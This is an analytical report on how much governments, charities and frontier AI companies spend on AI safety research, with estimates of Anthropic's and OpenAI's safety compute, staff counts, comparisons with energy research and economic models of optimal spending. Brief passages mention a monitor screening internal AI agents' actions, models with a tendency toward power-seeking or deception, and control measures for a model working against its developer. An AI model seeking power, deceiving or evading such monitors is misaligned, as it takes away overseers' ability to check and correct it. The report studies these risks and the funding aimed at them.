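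AISI funds alignment research through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The original call for applications, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, describes a £15 million fund. By February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of up to £1 million each.

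The Alignment Project also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, charities, and public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia among its backers. Governments can have paid for at most 79% of the fund after OpenAI's contribution, and their actual share must be lower because the other companies and charities also contributed.

Counting the whole fund as British public spending would therefore overstate what taxpayers paid. The same money could also appear in several totals. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund back the Alignment Project, so their contributions may already be in the charitable total, and OpenAI may record its £5.6 million as safety spending in its own accounts. AISI's budget probably includes part of the fund too, so the public total above does not add the £27 million. Dividing the fund by contributor would prevent this double counting, but the published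 figures give a separate amount only for OpenAI.

The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. A quarter of that, $5 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

Contributions in kind are harder to value. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. At face value the companies would be the larger funders, but the credits presumably cost them less than the retail price, because running a model for one more customer is much cheaper than developing it. Most of the lab's work may also fall outside AI safety research, because the lab will use AI to detect biological threats.

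### A charity that owns part of an AI company

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, but its giving belongs in the charitable total because it is legally a nonprofit and makes grants to other organisations. Its grants do not come out of OpenAI's research budget, so adding them to the company's own safety spending would not count anything twice unless the foundation paid for work at OpenAI.

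But the foundation is less independent of OpenAI than a government is. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience team, and the value of the foundation's stake depends on OpenAI's commercial success. If OpenAI lost much of its value, the foundation would have less to give away just as the company came under pressure to cut its own safety work. A researcher with grants from both the foundation and OpenAI therefore depends on the fortunes of a single company.

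Counting the foundation's expected $250 million as corporate rather than charitable funding would reduce the 2026 charitable total by about 14%, to roughly $1.5 billion. The 2025 total would not change, because the foundation gave nothing to AI safety that year.

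## How much do frontier AI companies spend on safety research?

Anthropic probably spends around $0.7 billion a year on computing power for safety research, not counting salaries. This estimate is based on its computing bill and the share of its research computing that went to safety during one week in July, both of which Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026. Charities and the main public programmes together spent about $675 million on AI safety in 2025, including policy work and routine testing, so Anthropic alone may now spend as much as they did.

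Neither figure is a safety budget, and AI companies may not be able to publish one. The economist Gan (2026) observes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that they do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit their safety work. Most of the evidence is about computing power, or "compute", which is these companies' largest expense but only part of what research costs.

### Three scopes for company safety work

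Company safety work includes activities with very different costs, and a total means little until its scope is clear.

| Scope | What it covers | Main difficulty in counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment and interpretability research | Some of the results also make models more capable |
| Middle | The narrow scope, plus tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse | Much of the testing before a launch is routine |
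| Broad | The middle scope, plus security, enforcement of usage rules and training on human feedback | A company would need much of this to sell any product |

A test for dangerous capabilities might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards include classifiers, models that scan conversations for signs of misuse. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model more pleasant and useful to paying customers.

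The total can change several-fold depending on which activities count as safety research, because the activities added by a broader definition grow with the business. An interpretability experiment may need one model for a few days, whereas a misuse classifier has to process customer traffic all year. Companies also use human feedback in turning nearly every model into a product.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, and they include a made-up disclosure to show the format. In it, research that does little to make models more capable takes 4% of compute and safeguard classifiers take another 4%, so counting the classifiers as safety doubles the safety total to 8%. If a company also counted training on human feedback, and this took a further 8%, its total would rise to 16%, four times the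 original figure, without any change in what it did.

Even within the narrow scope, work that serves two purposes is hard to classify. A method for making a model follow instructions more faithfully may reduce the risk of an accident and also make the model more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research, because their capabilities category includes work that benefits both safety and capabilities. A company that counted the same work as safety research could report a much larger safety share.

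### Anthropic's filing and the 6% figure

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. The filing reports the company's total spending on compute, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses that total to estimate how much went to research.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
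| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because the figure for free access is a maximum. By this estimate, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, which includes its staff's use of its AI model, Claude.

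The filing doesn't divide this money between safety and other research. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and assesses it as a whole rather than by workload. The safety share comes from a separate post Anthropic published in September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that AI companies could publish about their research.

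According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Applied to the estimate from the filing, this gives

6% × $5.93 billion ≈ $0.36 billion per half-year, or about $0.7 billion a year.

Safety also took about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. That research is already included in the overall 6%, so the two percentages should not be added together. Because safety's share of AI-driven research was above 6%, its share of the remaining research compute was below 6%. If AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute, for example, safety's share of the rest would be 4%.

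### Why $0.7 billion could be too high

The biggest problem is that the 6% and the $5.93 billion may not cover the same uses of compute. The percentage refers to compute used for AI research and development, while the dollar figure also includes internal use. For example, it includes an accountant at Anthropic using Claude to check invoices, which presumably doesn't count as research and development. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion had nothing to do with research, the estimate would fall to about $0.57 billion a year.

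Idle machines create a similar mismatch. Anthropic pays for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it, so the bill covers spare and newly installed chips that did no research. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure sets aside 7% of compute for these chips. Anthropic's figure could be quite different, especially since the company reports more demand for compute than it can meet.

One week is also a short sample, so a large training run that began on 13 July would have lowered the safety share, and a large safety experiment would have raised it. Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels for that week's work, which adds some error even if the week was typical.

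It is also unclear how much of the 6% was research in the sense used for energy. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, calls it "safety work", but Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it "safety monitoring". Running a monitor day after day is routine work rather than research, and the difference could be large. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help, working on its main internal research platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before an agent could take it. It checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

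"Safety work" is probably the better description, because Anthropic's post treats agent oversight and compute allocation as separate measurements. But that doesn't prove the 6% excludes monitoring.

### Why it could be too low

Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative. According to The Business Times, it counted compute for projects that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. There could be many such projects, since a company has more reason to fund safety research that also improves its product.

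The estimate also uses average spending in the first half of 2026, although Anthropic's compute bill was doubling about every six months, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If research took the same share of the bill in the second quarter as in the first half, 6% of research compute was worth almost $0.9 billion a year. This second-quarter figure is a better guide to July, when Anthropic measured the safety share.

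These figures exclude salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself calls compute an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, because some of the research depends more on people. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses in 2025, so any estimate of what the company spends on safety staff is a guess. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. If 6% of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, they would add about $0.3 billion.

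Together, these corrections suggest a range of about $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year for mid-2026. The lower end assumes that some of the money in the base paid for things other than research, and the upper end combines second-quarter spending with the guess about salaries. The estimate's scope is probably between narrow and middle. It leaves out at least some safeguards, because classifiers that monitor customers' conversations would normally count as a cost of serving them. A total with a broad scope could be several times larger.

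### OpenAI and the 20% pledge

Anthropic would like other AI companies to publish comparable measurements, although it acknowledges that there is no standard method. In the same week in September, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Such reports help outsiders judge how safe the models are, but not how much the company spends on making them safer.

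OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If the share is still half, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly twice Anthropic's annual rate in the first half of the year.

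Safety research would receive $1.5 billion if its share of this $25 billion were 6%, and $0.25 billion if it were 1%. Anthropic's share is weak evidence of OpenAI's, since the two companies may have different priorities and would probably label projects differently. These figures exclude Google DeepMind's spending.

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. It pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for alignment research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge did not cover compute the company would buy later, although people often shorten it to "20% of OpenAI's compute".

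The distinction matters because OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. After two years of such growth, a fifth of the original capacity would be only about 2% of the total:

20% ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 2.2%.

If half of all compute went to research, that would be about 4% of research compute, less than Anthropic reported for its week in July. This assumes that "secured" meant capacity already in use. If OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not received, the pledge was for more compute.

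OpenAI disbanded the team for which it had made the pledge in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI may have continued to fund safety research elsewhere in the company, so the end of the team doesn't show how much it spends now.

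### A third of research budgets

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research compute would have been worth about $4 billion a year in the first half of 2026, five to six times the estimate of $0.7 billion.

The true gap is probably smaller. "Ethical use" covers problems such as unfair treatment and invasion of privacy, which Anthropic may not have included in its 6%. A budget also includes salaries as well as compute. A company that counted this broader range of work could get much closer to a third. But security, misuse enforcement and human feedback would have to make up about 27% of the research budget to close the gap, and counting them would not increase the amount of alignment research.

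Whether a company should spend that much depends partly on what the extra compute would achieve. Gan explores this with a model whose numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. The model follows one company through 18 months of very rapid AI progress. At the start, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. That safety share is close to Anthropic's, which is 6% of research compute, or about 4% of total compute.

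In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%),

where s is safety's share of all compute. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by half. A third of research compute would be about 18% of the total in this model, and learning would be about 46% faster.

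Under these assumptions, spending several times as much on safety therefore produces much less than several times as much progress. It can still be worthwhile, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk in the model. Gan starts from a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of human control. He takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as the upper end of a range that goes down to 25%. If the company raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by taking compute from customers, the probability falls to about 58%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

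Gan mainly asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces the service they receive now, while taking it from research delays better models and the compute the company could free up after developing them. The delay is shorter when research already has a larger share of compute. Moving one percentage point to safety delays the end of the development period by 0.11 months when research has 50% of compute, and by 0.09 months when it has 65%. With the same limit on lost services, Gan finds that research is the better source whenever its share exceeds 64%.

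Gan concludes from the filing that Anthropic is above this 64% line, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 didn't go to serving paying customers. But that share includes free users, internal use and safety research itself. Subtracting the maximum for free access and 6% of the remainder for safety leaves about 62%, and Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below the line. Part of that 62% is also internal use, so the filing isn't enough to determine which source would be cheaper for Anthropic.

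### Counting people instead of dollars

Staff counts are a useful check on spending figures because they don't depend on chip prices. A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

The person who made the count searched the web for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked at each. The technical list has 68 active organisations with 620 workers, and the non-technical list has 45 with 489. For organisations that also did other work, the number of safety workers was partly a guess.

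| Company | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | Not listed |
| **Total** | **90** | **20** |
| **Share of all workers counted** | **15%** | **4%** |

These four companies employ only about one in ten of the workers counted. The technical list also includes specialist firms such as Goodfire, an interpretability start-up with 29 workers, but these firms do not train the most capable general models.

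Critics objected to the choice of organisations. One noted that the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The compiler agreed to add more. The list now includes OpenAI, with ten workers, but still omits Anthropic and xAI. xAI is also missing from the technical list.

The company staff counts also look too low next to the spending estimates. If 40 people used $0.7 billion of compute a year, each would use about $18 million. Anthropic's total research compute is about $2.2 million per employee, counting salespeople and lawyers. The staff count is about a year older than the spending data, and Anthropic grew quickly in between, but a gap this wide suggests the count missed many people. The list places Anthropic under interpretability, which is only one part of its safety research.

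Other organisations have the same problem. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the center had about 18 technical workers, not the 10 listed. The researcher also noted that the count covers only people at self-described AI safety organisations, so it leaves out many academics who work on similar problems. The researcher added that Chinese groups are absent.

Other errors make the count too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which works on many aspects of AI, is listed with 25 non-technical workers, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40.

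### Does most safety research happen in companies?

Measured in money, the answer is probably yes. The fairest comparison uses 2025, because the charitable figures for 2026 are still projections. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. Gan estimates that at least 62% of its compute spending, or about $4.5 billion, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, $4.1 billion, for training Anthropic's models. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute, which brings the total for the two companies to roughly $12.5 billion.

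Charitable and public spending on AI safety research totaled an estimated $255 million to $620 million in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together would have matched this with compute alone if they had used between 2% and 5% of their research compute for safety. At 6%, they would have spent about $750 million.

The result depends on OpenAI's share, but not on salaries or on spending by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, which would only add to the companies' total. If Anthropic's share was 6% in 2025 but OpenAI's was only 1%, the two companies spent about $350 million on safety compute, which is within the range for everyone else. Whether the companies outspent everyone else would then depend on salaries and the remaining companies' spending.

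The threshold is similar for 2026. If charities give the expected $1.8 billion and one-third to two-thirds of it goes to research, total research spending outside the companies will be roughly $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to spend about $37 billion on research compute, so they would match that total if 2% to 4% of their compute spending went to safety.

The available count of staff gives the opposite result. Frontier AI companies had 90 of the 620 technical workers and would need more than 530, about six times as many, to outnumber everyone else. They could have that many if the count missed as many people as the spending figures suggest. If 6% of Anthropic's employees worked on safety, it would have about 320 safety workers instead of the 40 counted, which would raise the companies' share of technical staff to about 41%. Similar corrections for OpenAI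 and Google DeepMind could produce a majority. But the count also missed academics and Chinese researchers, and including them would lower the companies' share.

Measuring safety research by spending can give a different result from measuring it by staff, because a safety researcher at a frontier company may use millions of dollars of compute a year, whereas grants to outside groups often pay mostly for people. A company could double its recorded safety spending by running larger experiments with the same team. In Gan's baseline, doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth, so the companies' share of spending is probably larger than their share of progress.

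## Does comparing only government budgets understate AI safety effort?

Comparing only government budgets understates AI safety effort, and understates energy research by less. Governments pay for about 23% of energy research but only about 5% of AI safety research, broadly defined. Their budgets alone make energy research look about 440 times as well funded as AI safety research. Counting all funders lowers the ratio to about 93.

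### Four ways to count

The table uses 2025 figures where they exist. Italics mark sums, midpoints and ratios calculated from the spending figures and assumptions in the preceding sections. Ranges are in brackets.

| What counts | Energy | AI safety | Energy ÷ AI safety | Value of an extra AI safety dollar (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments only | $55 billion | *$125 million* (*$70–250 million*) | *440* (*220–790*) | *100* |
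| Governments and charities | $55 billion | *$400 million* (*$255–620 million*) | *140* (*90–220*) | *31* |
| All funders, broad scope | *$242 billion* | *$2.6 billion* (*$1.7–3.6 billion*) | *93* (*67–146*) | *21* |
| All funders, narrow scope | *$55 billion* (*$27–82 billion*) | *$0.7 billion* (*$0.3–1.4 billion*) | *79* (*20–270*) | *18* |

If the two fields were equally important and tractable, then under the 1/R rule an extra dollar for AI safety research would be worth 440 extra dollars for energy research on the government-only count, and 93 on the broad count. The last column rescales these values to show how much each wider count lowers the government-only value.

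The second row adds half of what charities gave to AI safety in 2025, because half is the middle of the range for the share that pays for research. The energy figure stays the same because the IEA's totals cover governments, companies and venture investors but not charities. Even $1 billion of charitable giving to energy research would raise the ratio by less than 2%.

The broad row counts all company and venture capital spending on energy research, including the carmakers' share. For AI safety, it adds $2.2 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is four times $550 million, the midpoint of the estimates for their safety compute in 2025. The factor of four allows for misuse classifiers and training on human feedback, but it is based on made-up proportions because neither company has published real ones. A factor of two would make the ratio of energy to AI safety spending about 160, and a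 factor of eight would make it about 50. The row leaves out salaries and the other frontier companies, so the AI safety total could well be higher.

The narrow row is the least reliable. High-risk energy research has no agreed boundary, so the row uses public energy research spending instead. The low end assumes that half of this money goes to high-risk work, and the high end adds all venture capital. On the AI side, the row should include only alignment and interpretability, but Anthropic's 6% also covers evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The row therefore counts three-quarters of the $950 million that governments, charities and the two companies spent before the broad-scope items are added, with a range from half to all. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a rough world total of $700 million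 to $1.25 billion, which is consistent with $950 million but depends just as heavily on definitions. The resulting ratio could be anywhere between 20 and 270, so the narrow scope could make AI safety look either more or less neglected than the broad one.

### Why the ratio moves

The size of the missing sums doesn't matter by itself. What matters is the share of each field that governments pay for:

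ratio for all funders = government-only ratio × (government share of AI safety ÷ government share of energy)

440 × (4.8% ÷ 22.7%) ≈ 93

Including non-government funders multiplies the energy total by 4.4 and the AI safety total by about 21, so comparing only government budgets understates AI safety effort relative to energy research. The ratio of energy to AI safety funding would stay the same only if governments paid for the same share of both fields. Uncertainty about the government share of energy research has a modest effect. With all funders included, the ratio would be about 105 if governments paid for a fifth of energy research and about 63 if they paid for a third.

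On the 80,000 Hours scale, the broad count cuts AI safety's lead in neglectedness from 5.3 points to 3.9. 80,000 Hours wants a four-point gap for reasonable confidence in a ranking. If the two fields scored equally on everything else, AI safety's overall lead would fall from well above that threshold to just below it.

The ratio also depends on the year. If the 2026 projections hold and companies devote the same share of research compute to safety as in the 2025 estimate, the broad AI safety total will be about $7.5 billion. The ratio would then be about 32, assuming that energy research and public AI safety budgets stay the same. Comparing only government budgets would still give a ratio of 440, because nearly all of the growth comes from companies and charities.

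### Company money on one side only

Counting company spending for AI safety but not for energy makes AI safety look less neglected than counting it for both. It compares $55 billion of government spending on energy research with $2.6 billion of government and company spending on AI safety research, a ratio of 21. Including the $160 billion that companies spend on energy research raises the ratio to about 83.

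Comparing all energy research with only government spending on AI safety is a larger mistake in the opposite direction. Total energy research spending is about 1,900 times the $125 million that governments spend on AI safety, and this ratio is 21 times the matched one. The mistake is easy to make because the IEA publishes corporate and venture totals for energy, but no comparable source exists for AI safety. From the same underlying figures, the two mistakes can produce ratios that differ by a factor of about 90.

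Company spending on AI safety may deserve less than full weight, but applying the same discount to both fields would change the ratio little, because companies and investors supply most of the money in each. Counting company and venture money at half its value gives about $149 billion for energy research and $1.5 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 99.

### Carmakers' engines and human feedback

Carmakers account for $85 billion of the energy total. Much of their research is on making cars use less fuel, which helps both the climate and car sales. Training AI models on human feedback likewise helps both safety and sales. Anyone who counts the carmakers' work as energy research needs a reason not to count this training as safety research.

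| | Count human feedback | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Count carmakers | *93* | *161* |
| Leave them out | *60* | *105* |

The ratio of energy research funding to AI safety research funding is 93 or 105 if private money is counted for both fields or for neither, so the choice between those two rules makes little difference. Counting private money for only one field can give a ratio as low as 60 or as high as 161.

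The official definition requires research to be novel, and once the method is established, paying people to rate a model's answers is closer to production than to research. This is an argument for treating the two fields differently, but the same objection applies to much of what carmakers report as R&D. A stricter rule would count new methods and exclude routine product work in both fields.

The IEA and Anthropic count dual-purpose work differently. The IEA splits it between its purposes, crediting two-fifths of carmakers' R&D to energy. Reuters reported that Anthropic counted compute as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic's rule would probably lower the IEA's energy total if applied to carmakers, and the IEA's rule would raise Anthropic's 6% figure for safety. The table's figures therefore probably make AI safety look slightly more neglected than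 a common rule would.

### A 10,000-fold gap, recomputed

An online comparison of climate change and AI safety reported that climate change received about 10,000 times as much money. It used climate-related finance of around $500 billion a year and the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk in total. Those figures give a ratio of only about 3,600. A ratio of 10,000 requires AI safety spending of $50 million a year, so the writer may have spread the $140 million over several years.

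The climate figure covers finance from many sources, most of it for deploying existing technology, while the AI figure covers one charity. Most of that charity's total went to OpenAI and a security policy think tank, so not all of it was for safety research.

Replacing climate finance with the $55 billion of public spending on energy research lowers the ratio from 10,000 to 1,100. Replacing the $50 million with the $400 million that governments and charities spent on AI safety research in 2025 lowers it further, to 140. Part of the second drop comes from growth in spending since the comparison appeared, not only from adding funders it left out.

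The comparison could also keep the deployment money and include the cost of running safeguards in AI products. The broad AI safety total of $2.6 billion includes some of that cost, and $500 billion is about 190 times that total. Either way, most of the 10,000-fold gap comes from comparing different kinds of spending.

### How much would be enough?

A ratio of 93 shows that energy research gets more money than AI safety, but not that AI safety gets too little. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) compares AI safety with ordinary consumption instead. He asks how much income people should give up to lower a one-off risk that AI kills everyone.

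In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best division, the share s spent on reducing it satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do, which is about 180 times annual consumption per person. Multiplying an effectiveness of 0.01 by a 1% risk and this ratio of 180 gives 1.8%, so Jones suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP a year could be justified.

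The full model's baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

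Jones cites Covid-19 as a precedent. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount. The precedent also shows that his "spending" need not be research and could include the cost of delaying a profitable product.

One per cent of US GDP is over $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), more than the whole world spends on energy research. Governments in the IEA's member countries spend about a twentieth of that share, 0.05% of GDP, on energy research, down from 0.1% after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

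The largest defensible total for AI safety spending in 2026 is about $20 billion worldwide. It starts with all $1.8 billion of expected charitable giving, $0.25 billion from governments and $8.9 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company figure assumes that 6% of research compute goes to safety and multiplies the result by four to cover a broad scope of work. The total then doubles the company figure to include salaries and other frontier companies. Jones's 1% is still more than 15 times as large, even though it covers only the United States.

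Anthropic's total operating expenses set an upper limit on its safety spending, however safety work is defined. They were $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Even if all of that had gone to safety, 1% of US GDP would still have been about 25 times as much.

Counting company money makes the shortfall look smaller. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) uses Jones's results to argue that spending is more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a thousand times, too low. The post converts 1% to 8% of US GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. If $290 billion is more than a thousand times current spending, then current spending is below $290 million, which is near the bottom of the range for governments and charities alone. But $290 billion is only about 110 times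 the broad total for 2025 and about 15 times the largest total for 2026.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the low probabilities of catastrophe that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts. But their calculation assumes that these payments make a good outcome certain, which no research budget can guarantee.

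### What would the money achieve?

The main objection to Jones's estimate is that he assumes how well spending works instead of measuring it. In his own results, the best amount to spend drops to zero if spending a year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk instead of half. The optimum rises from 7.2% of GDP when a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk to 15.8% at 50%, then falls to 12.5% at 80% because very effective research needs less money. A large gap between actual and optimal spending is therefore a poor measure of what the next dollar would achieve.

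Gan's and Jones's models differ widely on the cost of reducing the risk by about a third. In Gan's model, an AI company takes compute from customers and spends more of it on safety early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services over 18 months. At Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about $46 billion a year according to Tom's Hardware, that share of 18 months' sales would be about $8 billion. Jones's baseline cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, but at a cost of 15.8% of US GDP for ten years, or about $49 trillion. The two models differ in many ways, and revenue is a crude measure of what customers lose, but a gap of several thousandfold shows how little is known about the cost of reducing the risk.

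The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Paying that much to lower a person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points implies a value of about $40 million per life, four times Jones's figure. The discrepancy appears to arise because the March 2025 draft measures income and spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline would return about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

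A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. By the same reasoning, an extra $1 billion would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.003% of that risk. The required benefit per dollar is the same, but the first few billion dollars should achieve it more easily than the last because of diminishing returns. The field could not absorb $310 billion quickly, since that would be about $280 million for each of the roughly 1,100 AI safety workers in the 2025 count.

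Counting more funders changes the value of the next dollar more when returns diminish quickly. In Jones's baseline, halving the removable risk takes a year's GDP, so $20 billion of existing work reduces the value of the next dollar by less than 0.1%. Under the 1/R rule, raising the AI safety total from $125 million to $2.6 billion reduces it by 95%. Jones's conclusion holds when company money is included largely because, on his curve, that money barely changes the value of the next dollar.

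*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims conflict with people's) would harm humans, and don't ask whether it would have an incentive to. If it had little incentive, the risk used in the model could be lower. But Jones's risk also includes people using AI to make a deadly virus, where the AI's own incentives matter less.

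Jones's model compares AI safety spending only with consumption, so even if he is right that safety deserves much more money, the model doesn't show that it should come before energy research. The IEA reports that several long-running US energy research programmes produced benefits at least three times their costs, and that some work on geothermal energy, wind and efficient buildings returned several hundred dollars for each dollar spent. AI safety research has no comparable record. The energy figures are averages for past programmes, though, and additional spending might return less.

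## What safety research do companies do, and who can use it?

Most of the safety research that frontier AI companies publish is about training models to behave well, understanding how they work internally, and testing them before release. Anyone can use these papers, and other researchers cite them heavily. But the companies keep other results private, along with most of the data that outsiders would need to check claims about models already in use.

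Publications are better evidence than spending figures of what safety research companies do and who can use it, although they cover only what a company chose to release. Two companies with the same safety budget could work on different problems and publish very different amounts.

### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best.

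| Topic | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the answer | 31 |
| Interpretability | Work out what the numbers inside a model represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gain resources or influence | 3 |
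| Honesty | Make models report what they "believe", and detect when they don't | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to today's neural networks that offer stronger guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build a model with a deliberate fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
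| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. The counts of zero are less certain because Delaney and colleagues' title search missed relevant DeepMind work such as "Melting Pot 2.0", a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. They also left out most papers whose first author worked elsewhere.

Anthropic's count, on the other hand, includes "Circuit Updates", a series of interpretability notes. In the comments on IAPS's forum post about *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one of the researchers explained that they let each company decide what to call a paper. (IAPS is the think tank that published the study.)

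### What a company gains from each topic

Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for a company to work on each topic: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation and a more useful product. They reasoned about these incentives rather than measuring them, and did not consider the values of the companies' leaders and staff.

Human feedback does well on all three, since it makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. Even within this area, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that are ready to use. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges, is less attractive because it may need years of further work.

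Interpretability fits the pattern less well. Few customers notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect, although good work may help a company hire. Anthropic wrote most of the papers, so the high count may be due more to its history and values than to incentives all three companies share.

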